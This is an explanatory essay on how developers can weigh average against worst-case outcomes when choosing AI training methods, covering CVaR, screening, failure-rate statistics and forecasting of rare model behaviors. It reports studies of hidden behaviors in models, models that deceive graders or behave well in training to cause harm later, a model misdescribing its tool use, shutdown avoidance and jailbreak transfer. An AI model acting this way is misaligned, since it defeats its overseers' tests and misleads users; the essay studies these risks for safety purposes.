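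The best of several runs is the wrong figure to report if users will train the method only once, because it exaggerates the performance they can expect. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) measured this exaggeration on 1,965 datasets, using AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. For random forests, which combine many randomized decision trees, reporting the best of 5 seeds instead of the mean added 0.012 to the AUC, and reporting the best of 100 added 0.026. Logistic regression gave the same result with every seed, so reporting the best one made no difference.

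Some of the apparent gain can also come from luck in testing. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model to Chatbot Arena, a website that rates models by having people vote on pairs of answers. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. A developer should therefore choose the best run with one test and measure its quality with another.

Choosing by score doesn't remove failures that the score doesn't reflect. If 5% of runs produce a dangerous model and the danger is unrelated to the score, the highest-scoring model from ten runs still has a 5% chance of being dangerous. If the dangerous models cheat on the test and always score highest, that chance rises to about 40%.

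### When testing and retraining don't help

Some failures are hard to find even when a tester is looking for them. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained each of 56 models to have one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, and not to admit it. An AI agent questioned each model and then made up to ten guesses about its behavior. One of the guesses was right in 35.5% of attempts. With the most useful extra tool, which had the model complete many different pieces of text, the figure rose to 58.0%.

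If c were 35.5% in the screening formula, 3.3% of released models would be bad, and A would beat B only while L was below 121. If c were 58.0%, the limit would be 232. The real value of c could be higher, because the tested models had been trained to hide their behavior and the agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, which is far from the strongest model available now. It could also be lower, because the agent knew there was something to find, and a developer testing a new model doesn't know that. Since every model had a planted behavior, the experiment couldn't measure how often the agent would flag a harmless one.

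Success also depended on the behavior. Without extra tools, the agent identified one behavior related to animal welfare in 60 of 64 attempts, but identified a tendency to defer to users in only 17 of 64. If a set of tests almost never catches one type of failure, a single value of c for the whole set can hide that. For that type, screening barely changes the risk, and the break-even point returns to about 48.

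Retraining may also repeat the failure. The screening formula treats training runs as independent, but a commenter on MacDermott's post objects that attempts at alignment are likely to succeed or fail together. In an extreme case, there might be a 5% chance that method A always produces bad models and a 95% chance that it never does. If the method is bad, a developer that retrains until a model passes will eventually release a bad one, because each has a 10% chance of passing the test. The overall risk is therefore 5%, the same as without a test.

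Switching to method B after the first failed test avoids this. The chance of releasing a bad model is then 0.5%, and A is worth trying first as long as L is below 1,245, the same limit as with independent runs. A failed test is evidence about the method as well as the model, so a developer that doesn't know why a model failed shouldn't simply use the same method again.

Runs are especially likely to share failures when a developer repeats only the later stages of training, which is often all it can afford for a leading model. Chang and colleagues took the 10% of jailbreak prompts that worked most often on one model and tried them on others. These prompts worked 99.4% as often on a model from the same pretraining run with a new safety-training seed, and 93.1% as often on a model from a new pretraining run. For failures like these, rerunning safety training with a new seed hardly provides an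 independent sample.

Changing the later training to correct a known failure can work much better than repeating the same training. But the result is a new training method, and if the developer designed it around the failed test, passing that test is weaker evidence than it was before.

### Where the average is enough

The average is enough for many research comparisons. A researcher testing whether a new data mixture improves accuracy usually doesn't release the resulting models, so a bad run does little harm beyond wasting some computing time.

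Choosing by average performance also suits a team that trains hundreds of small forecasting models, if the team's total loss is the sum of the models' losses and no single failure can do serious damage. It suits image classifiers like Jordan's when only accuracy matters.

Average performance can also be the right basis for choosing a product used by many people if the product is easy to replace, its mistakes are reversible and the developer monitors it well. Suppose that a bad model would do 2,000 points of damage spread evenly over a year, but the developer notices and withdraws it after a week. The damage is then about 38 points. This is below the break-even point of 48, so A would still be the better choice without any screening, even if the developer had no replacement for the rest of the year. This reasoning only holds if withdrawing the model ends the harm. Withdrawal can't do that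 if, for example, the developer has published the model's weights and other people have already copied them.

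## When should the worst outcomes decide instead?

The worst outcomes should decide when a developer can't calculate an average it trusts, because tests miss the failures that matter or because nobody knows how likely or harmful those failures are. An average that counts the harm correctly is often cautious enough in the other cases where people argue for caution, such as when harm is irreversible, when one model can fail all its users at once, or when a developer may train only one model.

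### Irreversible harm

If a model helps someone spread a disease, neither its developer nor any later success can undo the deaths. The risk also accumulates with each new model. If each had a 1% chance of causing an irreversible disaster, the chance of at least one in 50 models would be 39%.

A defender of averages can reply that irreversible harm is simply very large harm, so the developer should put a higher price on a bad run. That is right as far as it goes, but a direct comparison of two methods leaves out the option of waiting. Take the invented methods A and B again, and suppose that releasing a bad model is as bad as a score of −40. A then averages 85.4, slightly more than B's 85. Now suppose the developer trains one model with each method and gives users B's model for the first tenth of the planned service period. It spends that time finding out whether A's model is bad, and switches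 to it if it is good. The average over the whole period is:

0.1 × 85 + 0.9 × (0.95 × 92 + 0.05 × 85) ≈ 91.0

Waiting gains more than five points over releasing A's model immediately, so an ordinary average already favors caution here. The calculation leaves out the cost of training two models and assumes that the extra testing correctly shows whether A's model is bad. If testing can't show this, waiting achieves very little.

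### A single training run

A developer that trains only one model has no later runs to make up for a bad one. The theorem behind expected utility doesn't require a choice to be repeated, but some critics think one-off choices call for a different rule.

*On The Independence Axiom*, an essay that defends choosing without that axiom, draws on ergodicity economics. This approach ranks gambles by how fast wealth grows over one long sequence of bets, instead of by the average over many people who each bet once. Suppose a bet is equally likely to raise a person's wealth by 50% or cut it by 40%. The average gain is 5% per round. But one win and one loss leave the person with 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 times their original wealth, so someone who keeps betting everything will almost certainly end up poor.

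For bets that multiply wealth, this rule amounts to maximizing the average logarithm of wealth, although the essay presents it as an alternative to expected utility. The logarithm is an ordinary utility function, so the cautious bettor still maximizes average utility. Training only once is therefore not enough reason to abandon averages, but it is a reason to check that the utility assigned to a ruinous outcome is low enough.

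### Failures that happen together

A thousand doctors who make independent mistakes will rarely all make one on the same day, but a model that serves millions of people can fail all of them at once. Suppose that a developer needs a model for a million uses. With method X, every run gives a model that fails in 1% of uses, independently. With method Y, 99 runs in 100 give a model that never fails, and the remaining run gives one that always fails. Both methods average 10,000 failures, but the expected harm depends on how harm grows with the number of failures, n:

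| Harm from n failures | Expected harm with X | Expected harm with Y | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| n | 10,000 | 10,000 | Equal |
| n² / 1,000,000 | 100 | 10,000 | X |
| 1,000,000 if there is any failure | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | Y |

Under all three rules, the harm from a million failures is 1 million. The squared rule could describe a model that runs payment systems, where people can work around a few failures but not a complete breakdown. The last rule could describe a model that might give out instructions for a weapon of mass destruction, where the first failure causes most of the harm.

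These two kinds of harm need different tail measures. If a model's score is the share of its uses without a failure, the worst 1% of runs average 99% for X and 0% for Y, so X does better on CVaR across runs. But Y has the lower failure rate across runs, because the chance of getting a model that ever fails is nearly 100% for X and 1% for Y. A developer has to know how the harm grows to tell which method is more cautious.

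Screening helps Y much more than X. Y's bad model fails every time, so a single test would expose it. X's models all fail equally often, so retraining wouldn't produce a better one. Y remains dangerous mainly if its bad model starts failing only after release, for example because the tests never include what triggers the failures.

The developer could also train ten models with Y and divide the users among them. Under the squared rule, this cuts the expected harm from 10,000 to 1,090, because the ten models are very unlikely to all be bad. But if even one bad model would be catastrophic, it raises the expected harm from 10,000 to about 95,600, because the developer has ten chances to get a bad model.

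Real models are also less independent than these ten. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) points out that only a few organizations can afford to create the leading base models, which means that many products built on them share the same weaknesses. Different base models also share much of their training data. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) found that sharing training data appeared to make separate systems fail the same people more often. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) describes Kleinberg and Raghavan's theoretical result that a shared scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker and still leave society worse off than noisier, independent judgments would.

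Buying models from several companies may not keep them from failing together. In the simulated financial markets of *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), two highly capable models from different companies were more correlated than two weak models from the same company. When the simulation included misleading information, the agents' synchronized failures produced tracking errors five to seven times as large as noise alone did. Simulated markets are weak evidence about other uses, and the effect of many more agents is untested.

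Shared failures do have some advantages, since one user's report can alert the developer to a problem that affects everybody, and one update can fix it for everybody. Developers can also still choose by an average when failures are correlated, since the expected harms in the table are averages. But averaging the number of failures is a mistake when the harm isn't proportional to that number.

### Failures that tests don't reveal

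Averaging harm requires an estimate of how often each kind of failure happens, and tests may not provide one. Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* discusses red teams, which search for inputs that make a model fail catastrophically. A red team that usually finds nothing could still have a small chance of finding such an input. For example, if each attempt has a 1 in 10 million chance of causing a catastrophic failure, 10,000 attempts will find none 99.9% of the time. At the same rate, the model would fail about 100 times in a billion uses. A misaligned model might also behave well during training so that it can cause harm later, in which case the tests would be weak evidence of how it will behave after release.

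A tail measure such as CVaR leaves out the same failures as the average if it's calculated from the same tests. If no tested model failed, the worst tenth of the results will look fine too. To choose between two methods, the developer needs other evidence about which is more likely to produce hidden failures, such as how each method rewards models or what researchers find inside the resulting models.

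Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2018 that developers should aim for worst-case guarantees, because a powerful system that fails catastrophically could quickly do irreversible damage. In his view, developers need systems that never fail too badly, even in unfamiliar situations or with small probability, so good average performance on the training distribution is not enough.

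Christiano limited this demand by distinguishing benign from malign failures. In a benign failure, a system performs poorly because it doesn't know how to handle a new situation, or an attacker exploits its confusion. A purchasing agent might misread an invoice and order a thousand spare parts, for example. In a malign failure, the system stays competent but works toward an unintended goal, as when the agent hides orders from its managers to gain resources for its own ends. Christiano thought it was neither necessary nor possible to eliminate all benign failures, even though they could be disastrous when the stakes are high. Malign failures seemed to him less likely and perhaps avoidable even in the worst case.

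A simple error can become competent work against what people want if a system guesses their preferences slightly wrong and then searches hard for the plan that best satisfies its guess. Christiano hoped that aiming for systems that accept correction would make the boundary between the two sharper, but called this hope speculative.

Malign failures may be easier to find because they use the model's intelligence, and a part of the model becomes intelligent only by doing something useful on the training data. Researchers might therefore be able to detect such a failure by studying how the model works on that data, without imagining every future situation. One commenter thought this argument assumed that models generalize poorly beyond their training data. Christiano replied that it assumes only that the intelligent parts of a model are active during training.

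The commenter was also skeptical of the methods Christiano proposed. An adversarial search has to find every way a system could fail, and it is hard to know when the search is complete. A mathematical proof needs a precise statement of the behavior to rule out, which nobody can write for "anything harmful", and checking it could take far more computation than training. Tools for looking inside models can also miss problems. Christiano answered that proofs might require little extra computation when the required property is easy to satisfy and the main task is hard to learn. The commenter agreed that this was possible.

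No developer can give such a guarantee for a leading model today, so requiring one doesn't help anyone choose between two current methods. Christiano later used the worst case mainly as a research method. *My research methodology* (2021) describes looking for training algorithms for which nobody can tell a plausible story that ends with a model deceiving people and resisting correction. In one such story, an AI chooses plans by how good their predicted results look on video to human judges. It might learn to tamper with the cameras, because a staged scene can look better than any real result.

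Christiano rejects an algorithm as a full solution if he can think of a plausible story in which it fails, even if he doesn't know whether the failure would really happen. Thinking of a story is often faster than running experiments, and an algorithm for which he can't find one should work under many different assumptions about future AI. He put the chance of finding such an algorithm at 25 to 50%, and did not expect a literal proof of safety. But a developer that must choose a method this month can't reject every method with a plausible failure story, so it also has to consider how likely each failure is.

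### When to assume the worst

In *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* (2021), Buck Shlegeris, another AI safety researcher, explained when that likelihood matters. Suppose a misaligned AI proposes actions and ten smart people check them for hidden tricks. The AI is searching for an action whose trick they will miss, so it makes little difference that most possible actions are harmless. The checkers should assume that a sufficiently capable AI will find a way past them if one exists.

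In ordinary training, by contrast, the algorithm that adjusts a model's weights doesn't search for dangerous models, although it may produce one anyway. If half of the models it could find were aligned, the developer would have a 50% chance of getting an aligned one. The risk therefore depends on how common dangerous models are among the possible results. Shlegeris admitted confusing these two situations until shortly before writing the post.

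There is a strong argument against choosing a training method by its minimum, the worst model it could ever produce. Almost any method could produce a terrible model with some tiny probability, so nearly all methods would rate as equally bad. We can distinguish between them by the share of runs that end in a dangerous model.

Worst outcomes matter more for the inputs to a finished model than for training runs, because people can choose the inputs. If a jailbreak works with only one prompt in a million, ordinary users will seldom come across it, but an attacker can search for it and share it. The developer should then ask how hard the prompt is to find, since the failure rate on ordinary requests is a poor guide. A cautious developer can reasonably use probabilities to assess its training runs and still consider the worst case when assessing attacks on the resulting model.

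Training can still make dangerous models more common without any malicious intent. For example, if graders reward answers that only look right, training may favor models that are good at misleading graders. The relevant frequency is therefore how common dangerous models are after training has had this effect.

Commenters on *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* disagreed about how useful worst-case assumptions are in machine learning. One wrote that these assumptions usually make problems impossible, citing the no-free-lunch theorem, which implies that no learning algorithm can predict well on every conceivable kind of data. Another replied that a more modest goal, low regret, is achievable even in the worst case. An algorithm has low regret if it does almost as well as the best strategy from a given set would have done in hindsight. A third commenter proposed quantiles as a compromise between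 the average and the worst case, and CVaR is another such compromise.

### Probabilities that nobody knows

CVaR is most useful when a developer has a rough probability for each outcome but doesn't fully trust it. Herdegen and Munari (2023), in *An elementary proof of the dual representation of Expected Shortfall*, derive a second formula for CVaR that makes this clear. For scores, it reads:

CVaR(α) = lowest possible value of the sum of q(s) × s

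The weights q(s) are new probabilities for the scores. They must add up to 1, and none can exceed 1/α times the original probability P(S = s). CVaR at 10% is therefore the worst average the developer could face if it had underestimated the probability of any outcome by up to a factor of ten.

For method A with α = 10%, the probability of a bad run can rise from 5% to 50%, which gives 0.5 × 30 + 0.5 × 92 = 61, the same CVaR as before. For method B, the worst reweighting puts all the weight on the runs that score 84, which gives 84.

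The developer can choose α by judging how far off its probabilities could be. The two methods have equal CVaR at α = 38.75%, which corresponds to probabilities that could be off by a factor of about 2.6. Method A has the higher CVaR if they could be off by a factor of two (85.8 compared with 84), and B does if they could be off by a factor of three (84 compared with 82.7).

Uncertainty about probabilities also matters more when failures are more severe. If a bad run counts as −40, A has the higher ordinary average. But doubling the probability of a bad run to 10% lowers A's average to 78.8, below B's.

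The CVaR formula doesn't protect against failures that nobody has thought of, because an outcome that starts with a probability of zero stays at zero. It also doesn't adjust the estimated harm of each outcome. If plausible estimates of the harm from a bad run fall on both sides of the break-even point, a cautious developer can act on the higher estimate, but it should say that this is a judgment and not a result of the formula.

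### Why finance turned to CVaR

The theoretical case for CVaR comes from finance, where it is usually called expected shortfall. Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, set out four properties that a sensible measure of risk should have:

- Monotonicity: an investment that never does worse than another isn't riskier.
- Translation invariance: adding a certain amount of cash reduces the risk by that amount.
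- Positive homogeneity: doubling an investment doubles its risk.
- Subadditivity: the risk of two investments together is no greater than the sum of their separate risks.

Value at risk, the quantile with its sign reversed, can violate subadditivity, meaning that the combined risk can exceed the sum of the separate risks. Suppose two products each have an independent 4% chance of causing a loss of 100. At the 5% level, each has a value at risk of 0, because its chance of a loss is below 5%. But the chance that at least one causes a loss is 7.84%, so their combined value at risk is 100. Expected shortfall, which here is the average loss in the worst 5% of cases, doesn't have this problem. It is 80 for each product and 103.2 for both together, well below the sum of 160.

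*Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, by Rockafellar and Uryasev, establishes CVaR's basic properties for distributions with jumps, such as the two-point distribution of method A. It also emphasizes that CVaR can be optimized efficiently with linear programming.

Banking rules changed in a similar way. J.P. Morgan popularized value at risk in the 1990s, and the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, soon adopted it. Critics doubted that value at risk captured rare large losses or encouraged banks to diversify. According to Herdegen and Munari, expected shortfall has since replaced it as the reference measure of market risk in Basel III. Swiss insurance regulation also uses expected shortfall, while the European Union's Solvency II rules for insurers use value at risk.

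Coherence is a weaker argument for AI developers than for investors, because subadditivity concerns combining investments and a developer that releases one model has nothing to combine. Even in finance, *Subadditivity re–examined* found that value at risk is subadditive in most practical applications and concluded that coherence alone is no reason to use a more complicated measure. Value at risk can fail to be subadditive when losses are rare and large, as with the two products above, and losses from dangerous training runs may be similar.

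*Risk Concentration and the Mean-Expected Shortfall Criterion* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2021) shows that expected shortfall is the only kind of measure that satisfies three standard conditions together with concentration aversion, which roughly means disliking large losses that occur together. Expected shortfall therefore suits a company whose products all depend on one model, but it would not suit a developer for whom any single failure is catastrophic.

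### Objections to CVaR

The choice of α remains partly arbitrary. Thinking of 1/α as a margin of error helps, but the developer still has to decide how large that margin should be. A developer can avoid choosing α to suit a favorite method by fixing it before training or by reporting results for several values. *Risk Aversion and Coherent Risk Measures* notes that expected shortfall may be only one of many coherent risk measures. For example, the average of the expected shortfalls at 1%, 10% and 50% is also coherent.

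CVaR also gives no credit for improvements above the tail. Suppose that a third method scores 84 in 10% of runs and 100 in the other 90%. Its 10% CVaR is 84, the same as B's, although its mean is 98.4 and B's is 85. One remedy is to combine the two measures, for example by ranking methods by:

(1 − w) × mean + w × CVaR(10%)

With this rule, the third method beats B for any w below 1, as it should. B beats A when w is above about 14.5%, so a modest weight on the tail is enough to reject A. The drawback is that somebody has to choose a second number.

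A deeper objection is that CVaR violates the independence axiom, as the earlier example of a partner's model showed. Under expected utility, a fair coin toss between two methods is worth the average of the two. Under CVaR, it can be worth less. A and B have 10% CVaRs of 61 and 84, which average 72.5, but a coin toss between them has a 10% CVaR of 70.5. *On the Concavity of Expected Shortfall* (2019) proves the general result.

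Hard limits can also violate independence. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) shows that this can happen when maximizing one reward while keeping the average of another above a fixed level.

In practice, the violation matters most when a developer makes decisions in stages. Gagne and Dayan (2021), in *Two steps to risk sensitivity*, give an example in which an agent has a 90% chance of getting 2 points. Otherwise it must choose between a certain 0 and a gamble with a 90% chance of 1 point and a 10% chance of losing 2. The agent judges everything by its 10% CVaR:

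| Option | CVaR when planning ahead | CVaR when the choice arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Gamble | 0.7 | −2 |
| Certain 0 | 0 | 0 |

The agent plans to gamble but abandons the plan when the time comes. A developer could likewise plan a risky repair in case a pretraining run disappoints, then switch to a safe one when it does, even though nothing unexpected has happened.

The agent also has a reason to avoid information. If it could commit to the gamble without learning whether it had missed the 2 points, it would keep the plan worth 0.7 instead of ending up with one worth 0. Wakker (1988), in *Nonexpected Utility as Aversion of Information*, argues that any violation of independence gives an agent a reason to avoid information in some situations. This is a serious drawback in a rule for safety decisions, because it could give a developer a reason not to look at a test result.

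Defenders of rules that let the worst outcomes decide answer that the agent should make a plan and stick to it. *On The Independence Axiom* describes a 1988 argument by the economist Peter Hammond, which derives the independence axiom from the assumptions that people follow through on their plans and that, at each step, they consider only what can still happen. Someone who gives up the second assumption can violate independence and still act consistently, by carrying out the original plan even when it no longer looks best.

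Gagne and Dayan show how to do this with CVaR. When the agent misses the 2 points, it has landed in what was originally the worst 10% of outcomes, so it should raise α from 10% to 100% and judge the gamble by its mean. The mean is 0.7, so the agent keeps to its plan. They also discuss applying CVaR at every stage to the CVaRs of the stages after it. This is also consistent, but the caution compounds from stage to stage. In one of their examples, the agent accepts a certain loss of 4 to avoid an extremely small chance of losing 5.

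The more practical solution for a developer is to apply CVaR once, to the final model it will release, and to write down before training how it will respond to each possible test result. The developer can then look at every result without changing its standard partway through. The plan covers only the results that somebody anticipated, so the developer would still have to make a new decision if a new kind of failure appeared.

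## How many runs and tests does it take to measure a rare failure?

To show with 95% confidence that a failure occurs less than once in N trials, a developer needs about 3N trials with no failures. This is practical for rates down to about one in a million if each trial is a single answer from a finished model. But if each trial is a full training run of a large model, even a rate of one in twenty usually takes too many runs to show.

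### Counting failed runs

Suppose that a fraction p of a method's training runs fail some requirement, and that the runs are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in n runs is:

P(no failures in n runs) = (1 − p)ⁿ

If one training run in 20 fails, there is a 77% chance that five runs will all succeed, and it takes 59 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. Reaching the same 95% chance takes 299 runs if one in 100 fails, and 2,995 if one in 1,000 fails. At 15,000 GPU-hours per run, the figure given earlier for a 7-billion-parameter model, 59 runs would take 885,000 GPU-hours.

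The same formula gives an upper bound on the failure rate after n runs without a failure. The bound is the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

95% upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Runs, none of which failed | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

If none of n independent runs fails, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n for large n. For three runs the bound is 63%, so three good runs can't rule out a failure rate that high, though they aren't evidence for it.

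A few runs are enough to reveal a common failure. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) describes eight training runs of a small language model that used an ordinary recipe and differed only in initial weights and data order. Five ended with a perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) between 19.0 and 19.7. The other three ended at 21.6, 24.4 and 39.5. Three failures in eight runs give a 95% interval of about 9% to 76% for the failure rate, which is wide but clearly shows a problem. The failed models looked better on the study's main measure, how easily a person can interpret a model's parameters, so the researchers decided which runs had failed by model quality alone, before calculating that measure.

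*One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) proposes that people who publish fine-tuned models also publish a "recipe card" showing how often repeated runs fall below a required score. The publisher chooses the highest acceptable failure rate and the acceptable chance of wrongly approving a recipe at that rate. If both are 10%, the recipe needs 22 runs without a failure. If both are 5%, it needs 59, and if both are 1%, it needs 459.

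A good recipe can also miss such a standard by bad luck. One that fails in 5% of runs is within a 10% limit, but it has only a 32% chance of completing 22 runs without a failure. With more runs, the standard can allow some failures, for example two in 59. Even so, this recipe would need 128 runs for an 80% chance of approval. The publisher has to fix the number of runs in advance, because adding runs until the result looks good gives a bad recipe extra chances to pass. If the publisher changes the recipe after a failure, it has to restart the count.

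Comparing two failure rates takes even more runs. A developer needs about 280 runs of each method to have an 80% chance of finding a significant difference between one that fails in 5% of runs and one that fails in 1%. Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculated that they needed about 11 to 40 seeds per configuration to detect differences in average score, and even that was more than they could run.

### Estimating CVaR from a few runs

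With 20 runs or fewer, the estimated 5% CVaR is simply the score of the worst run.

The invented method A, where 95% of runs score 92 and the rest score 30, has a true 5% CVaR of 30. With five runs, there is a 77% chance that no bad run appears and the estimate is 92, and the average estimate is 78. With 20 runs, the average estimate is still 52. Small samples overestimate CVaR on average because, when they miss the worst runs, the calculation uses better ones instead.

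Error bars may not show this. Chan and colleagues use bootstrap intervals, which only reuse the scores of existing runs. If five runs of method A all scored 92, the interval would have zero width.

The problem gets worse when a developer compares many methods and picks the one with the best estimated tail. Suppose that ten methods all behave like A, and an eleventh behaves like B, whose runs never score below 84. The developer runs each method equally often and picks the highest estimated 5% CVaR. It picks B only if every one of the other ten happens to show a bad run:

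| Runs per method | Chance of picking B |
|---|---|
| 5 | Less than 1 in a million |
| 20 | 1% |
| 59 | 61% |
| 103 | 95% |

Fifty-nine runs are enough to reveal a failure in any one of these methods 95% of the time, but not enough to choose reliably among eleven. It takes less compute to pick a method first, then run it again with new seeds and judge its worst outcomes from the new runs alone. If those runs reveal a failure, the developer moves on to the next candidate.

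Quantiles are easier to bound than CVaR. With 95% confidence, the lowest score in 59 runs is no higher than the true 5% quantile, whatever the shape of the distribution. CVaR has no such guarantee unless scores have a known minimum, because an unseen run could be arbitrarily bad. If scores can't go below zero and 59 runs all score 92, nearly 5% of runs could still score zero, so the 5% CVaR could be as low as about 1. After 299 such runs, that lower bound rises to about 74. A developer with a few dozen runs should therefore report the number of failures and an upper bound on the failure rate, which are easier to interpret than an estimated CVaR.

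### Cheaper substitutes for full runs

Nobody is likely to train a leading model 59 times just to measure its failure rate. A developer could instead repeat the method on small models, but this assumes that size doesn't change how often failures occur. Two studies suggest that it does, in opposite directions. In the PolyPythias experiments, loss spikes occurred only at the largest of five sizes, so the smaller models would have given no warning. Zhao and colleagues studied skills that only some runs learn and found that larger networks learned them more reliably. A developer can train models of several sizes and look for a trend, but this requires enough runs at each size to measure the failure rate.

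Another substitute is to fine-tune the same pretrained model several times. This works well if the failure arises during fine-tuning, but badly if it comes from pretraining. In the experiment by Chang and colleagues, most of the differences in jailbreak vulnerability came from pretraining.

The repeats can also add very little information. If ρ is the share of the variance between a method's models that comes from the pretraining run, m fine-tuned copies of one pretrained model are worth the following number of full runs for estimating the method's average:

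equivalent full runs = m / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

In that experiment, ρ was about 0.63 for overall vulnerability, so even an unlimited number of copies would provide only about as much information as 1.6 full runs.

A developer can also pool results from many methods to estimate a common spread. With three runs each of ten methods, the 95% interval for a shared standard deviation is 0.77 to 1.44 times the estimate, compared with 0.52 to 6.3 times for three runs of a single method. But pooling assumes that the methods have the same spread, and the spreads of Jordan's two sizes of BERT differed by a factor of ten. Chan and colleagues pooled differently, by ranking the algorithms on each Atari game and averaging the ranks. This can show which algorithm is generally more reliable, but a developer with a different task has to assume that the ranking also applies there.

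To estimate a failure rate from a standard deviation, the developer must also assume a shape for the distribution. Suppose method A's good runs score around 92, with a standard deviation of about 1 point, and the developer fits a bell curve to five of them. A score of 30 would be about 62 standard deviations below the mean, so the developer would conclude that a failure that actually happens in one run out of 20 is practically impossible.

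Pooling many tests of a few models can be even more misleading. *Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection* (2025) combines five sets of 200 trials, each with its own random seed, into one exact interval based on 1,000 trials. That is reasonable because the seeds control the tests, and the trials are independent by design. If five separately trained models each went through 200 trials without a failure, the same formula would put the upper bound on the failure rate at 0.3%. But if one model in 20 always fails, there is a 77% chance that none of the five is a bad one, however many trials each gets.

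*What Broke & Why* makes a similar distinction about what a single training run can show. One run was enough to measure how much text, on average, a fast drafting model could contribute before the main model rejected it, because the result varied little across many prompts. Showing that a method is stable requires more than one run, because stability means that runs differ little from each other.

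### Testing one model on realistic inputs

Estimating the failure rate across uses of one model takes much less compute, since each trial requires only one answer. The same formula gives the upper bound. If 3 million independent answers contain no failure, the rate is below one in a million with 95% confidence, provided that the test inputs resemble real ones and the judge recognizes every failure.

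Williams, Sheahan and colleagues address the first condition in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026). They argue that most safety tests give little evidence of how often a problem will occur in real use, because the tests cover too few situations, don't represent normal use and are easy for a model to recognize. Their method takes recent conversations with an older model, removes the last answer from each and has the new model write a replacement. The share of bad replacements is the predicted failure rate.

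OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports results from about 1.3 million conversations. The researchers recorded predictions for 20 kinds of bad behavior before GPT-5.4 Thinking was released, and made similar predictions for earlier models after their release. The median error was a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 would typically produce an estimate of about 7 or 15. The largest errors were around a factor of 10.

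Most of this error came from differences between the simulation and the real product, such as in how tools behaved. The models could hardly tell simulated conversations from real ones. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of simulated conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ones and nearly 100% of traditional tests. The simulation would also have revealed a new problem before release, in which a model used a browser tool as a calculator and presented this as a web search.

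The method can't measure behavior that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. At that rate, a billion messages would still contain 5,000 failures. OpenAI gives the example of a failure that happens once in ten million conversations. A million simulated conversations would have less than a 10% chance of including it. OpenAI therefore recommends using the method alongside adversarial tests.

### Forecasting beyond the test set

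A developer can learn more from a test by measuring how close each query came to causing a failure. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used this idea to predict what would happen with up to 90,000 queries after testing only a few hundred. Their method has five steps:

1. Collect m test queries and estimate the elicitation probability p of each, which is the chance that an answer to it shows the unwanted behavior. A query that the model refuses 999 times in 1,000 has p = 0.001, although a single test would probably record it as safe.
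2. Convert each probability into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), using natural logarithms. A probability of 0.001 gives a score of −1.93, and 0.5 gives 0.37.
3. Take the ten highest scores and estimate what share of all queries would score above each one. With 1,000 test queries, this is about 1 in 1,000 for the highest score and 1 in 100 for the tenth.
4. Fit a straight line to these ten points: log(share of queries above ψ) = aψ + b.
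5. Extend the line to a share of 1 in n, where n is the number of queries expected in use, and convert the score back with p = exp(−exp(−ψ)).

The score in the last step is an extreme quantile:

Q(n) = −(log n + b) / a

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums and minimums. For a wide range of distributions, the highest value in a large sample follows one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume one of these, the Gumbel distribution, whose upper tail is nearly straight on this scale.

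For example, suppose that a test of 1,000 queries gives the first two rows of this table. The line then rises by 0.5 each time the number of queries grows tenfold:

| Share of queries above the score | Score | Elicitation probability | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | −2.0 | 0.06% | Test |
| 1 in 1,000 | −1.5 | 1.1% | Test |
| 1 in 10,000 | −1.0 | 6.6% | Forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | −0.5 | 19% | Forecast |

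The most dangerous test query succeeds about once in 90 attempts, but among 100,000 queries the developer should expect one that succeeds about once in five.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. For each topic, they had a language model write 100,000 queries, then repeatedly divided these into small test sets and larger sets that represented real use. They forecast the worst-query risk (the highest elicitation probability in the larger set) for two Claude models and the pretrained models they were built from. To save computation, they mostly measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence or keyword.

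The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates, and the forecast was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler "log-normal" method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores and so depends mostly on ordinary queries.

The average error was still large, at 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50, compared with 2.4 for the log-normal method. If the 72% and the 1.7 come from the same set of forecasts, the remaining 28% must have been wrong by a factor of more than 3,000 on average. Many of these misses involve tiny probabilities, since the average error in the probability itself was below 0.02. But a developer who needs to know whether a risk is one in a thousand or one in a million can't rely on a single forecast. The average error fell with larger test sets, from about two orders of magnitude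 for most deployment sizes with 100 test queries to usually between 1.2 and 1.5 with 1,000.

The worst query isn't the only source of risk. If each query gets one answer, the chance of at least one failure in n queries is:

aggregate risk = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

If 100,000 queries each have a 1 in 20,000 chance of producing a failure, the aggregate risk, meaning the chance of at least one failure, is 99.3%. One forecasting method estimated aggregate risk from 1,000 test queries with an average error of 1.3 orders of magnitude, compared with 2.5 for the log-normal method.

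Jones and colleagues also studied misaligned choices, such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions under different system prompts and measured how likely it was to pick the misaligned answer. Their method's average error in the worst-case probability was 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the log-normal method. Answers to such questions may not predict what a model does in a real task.

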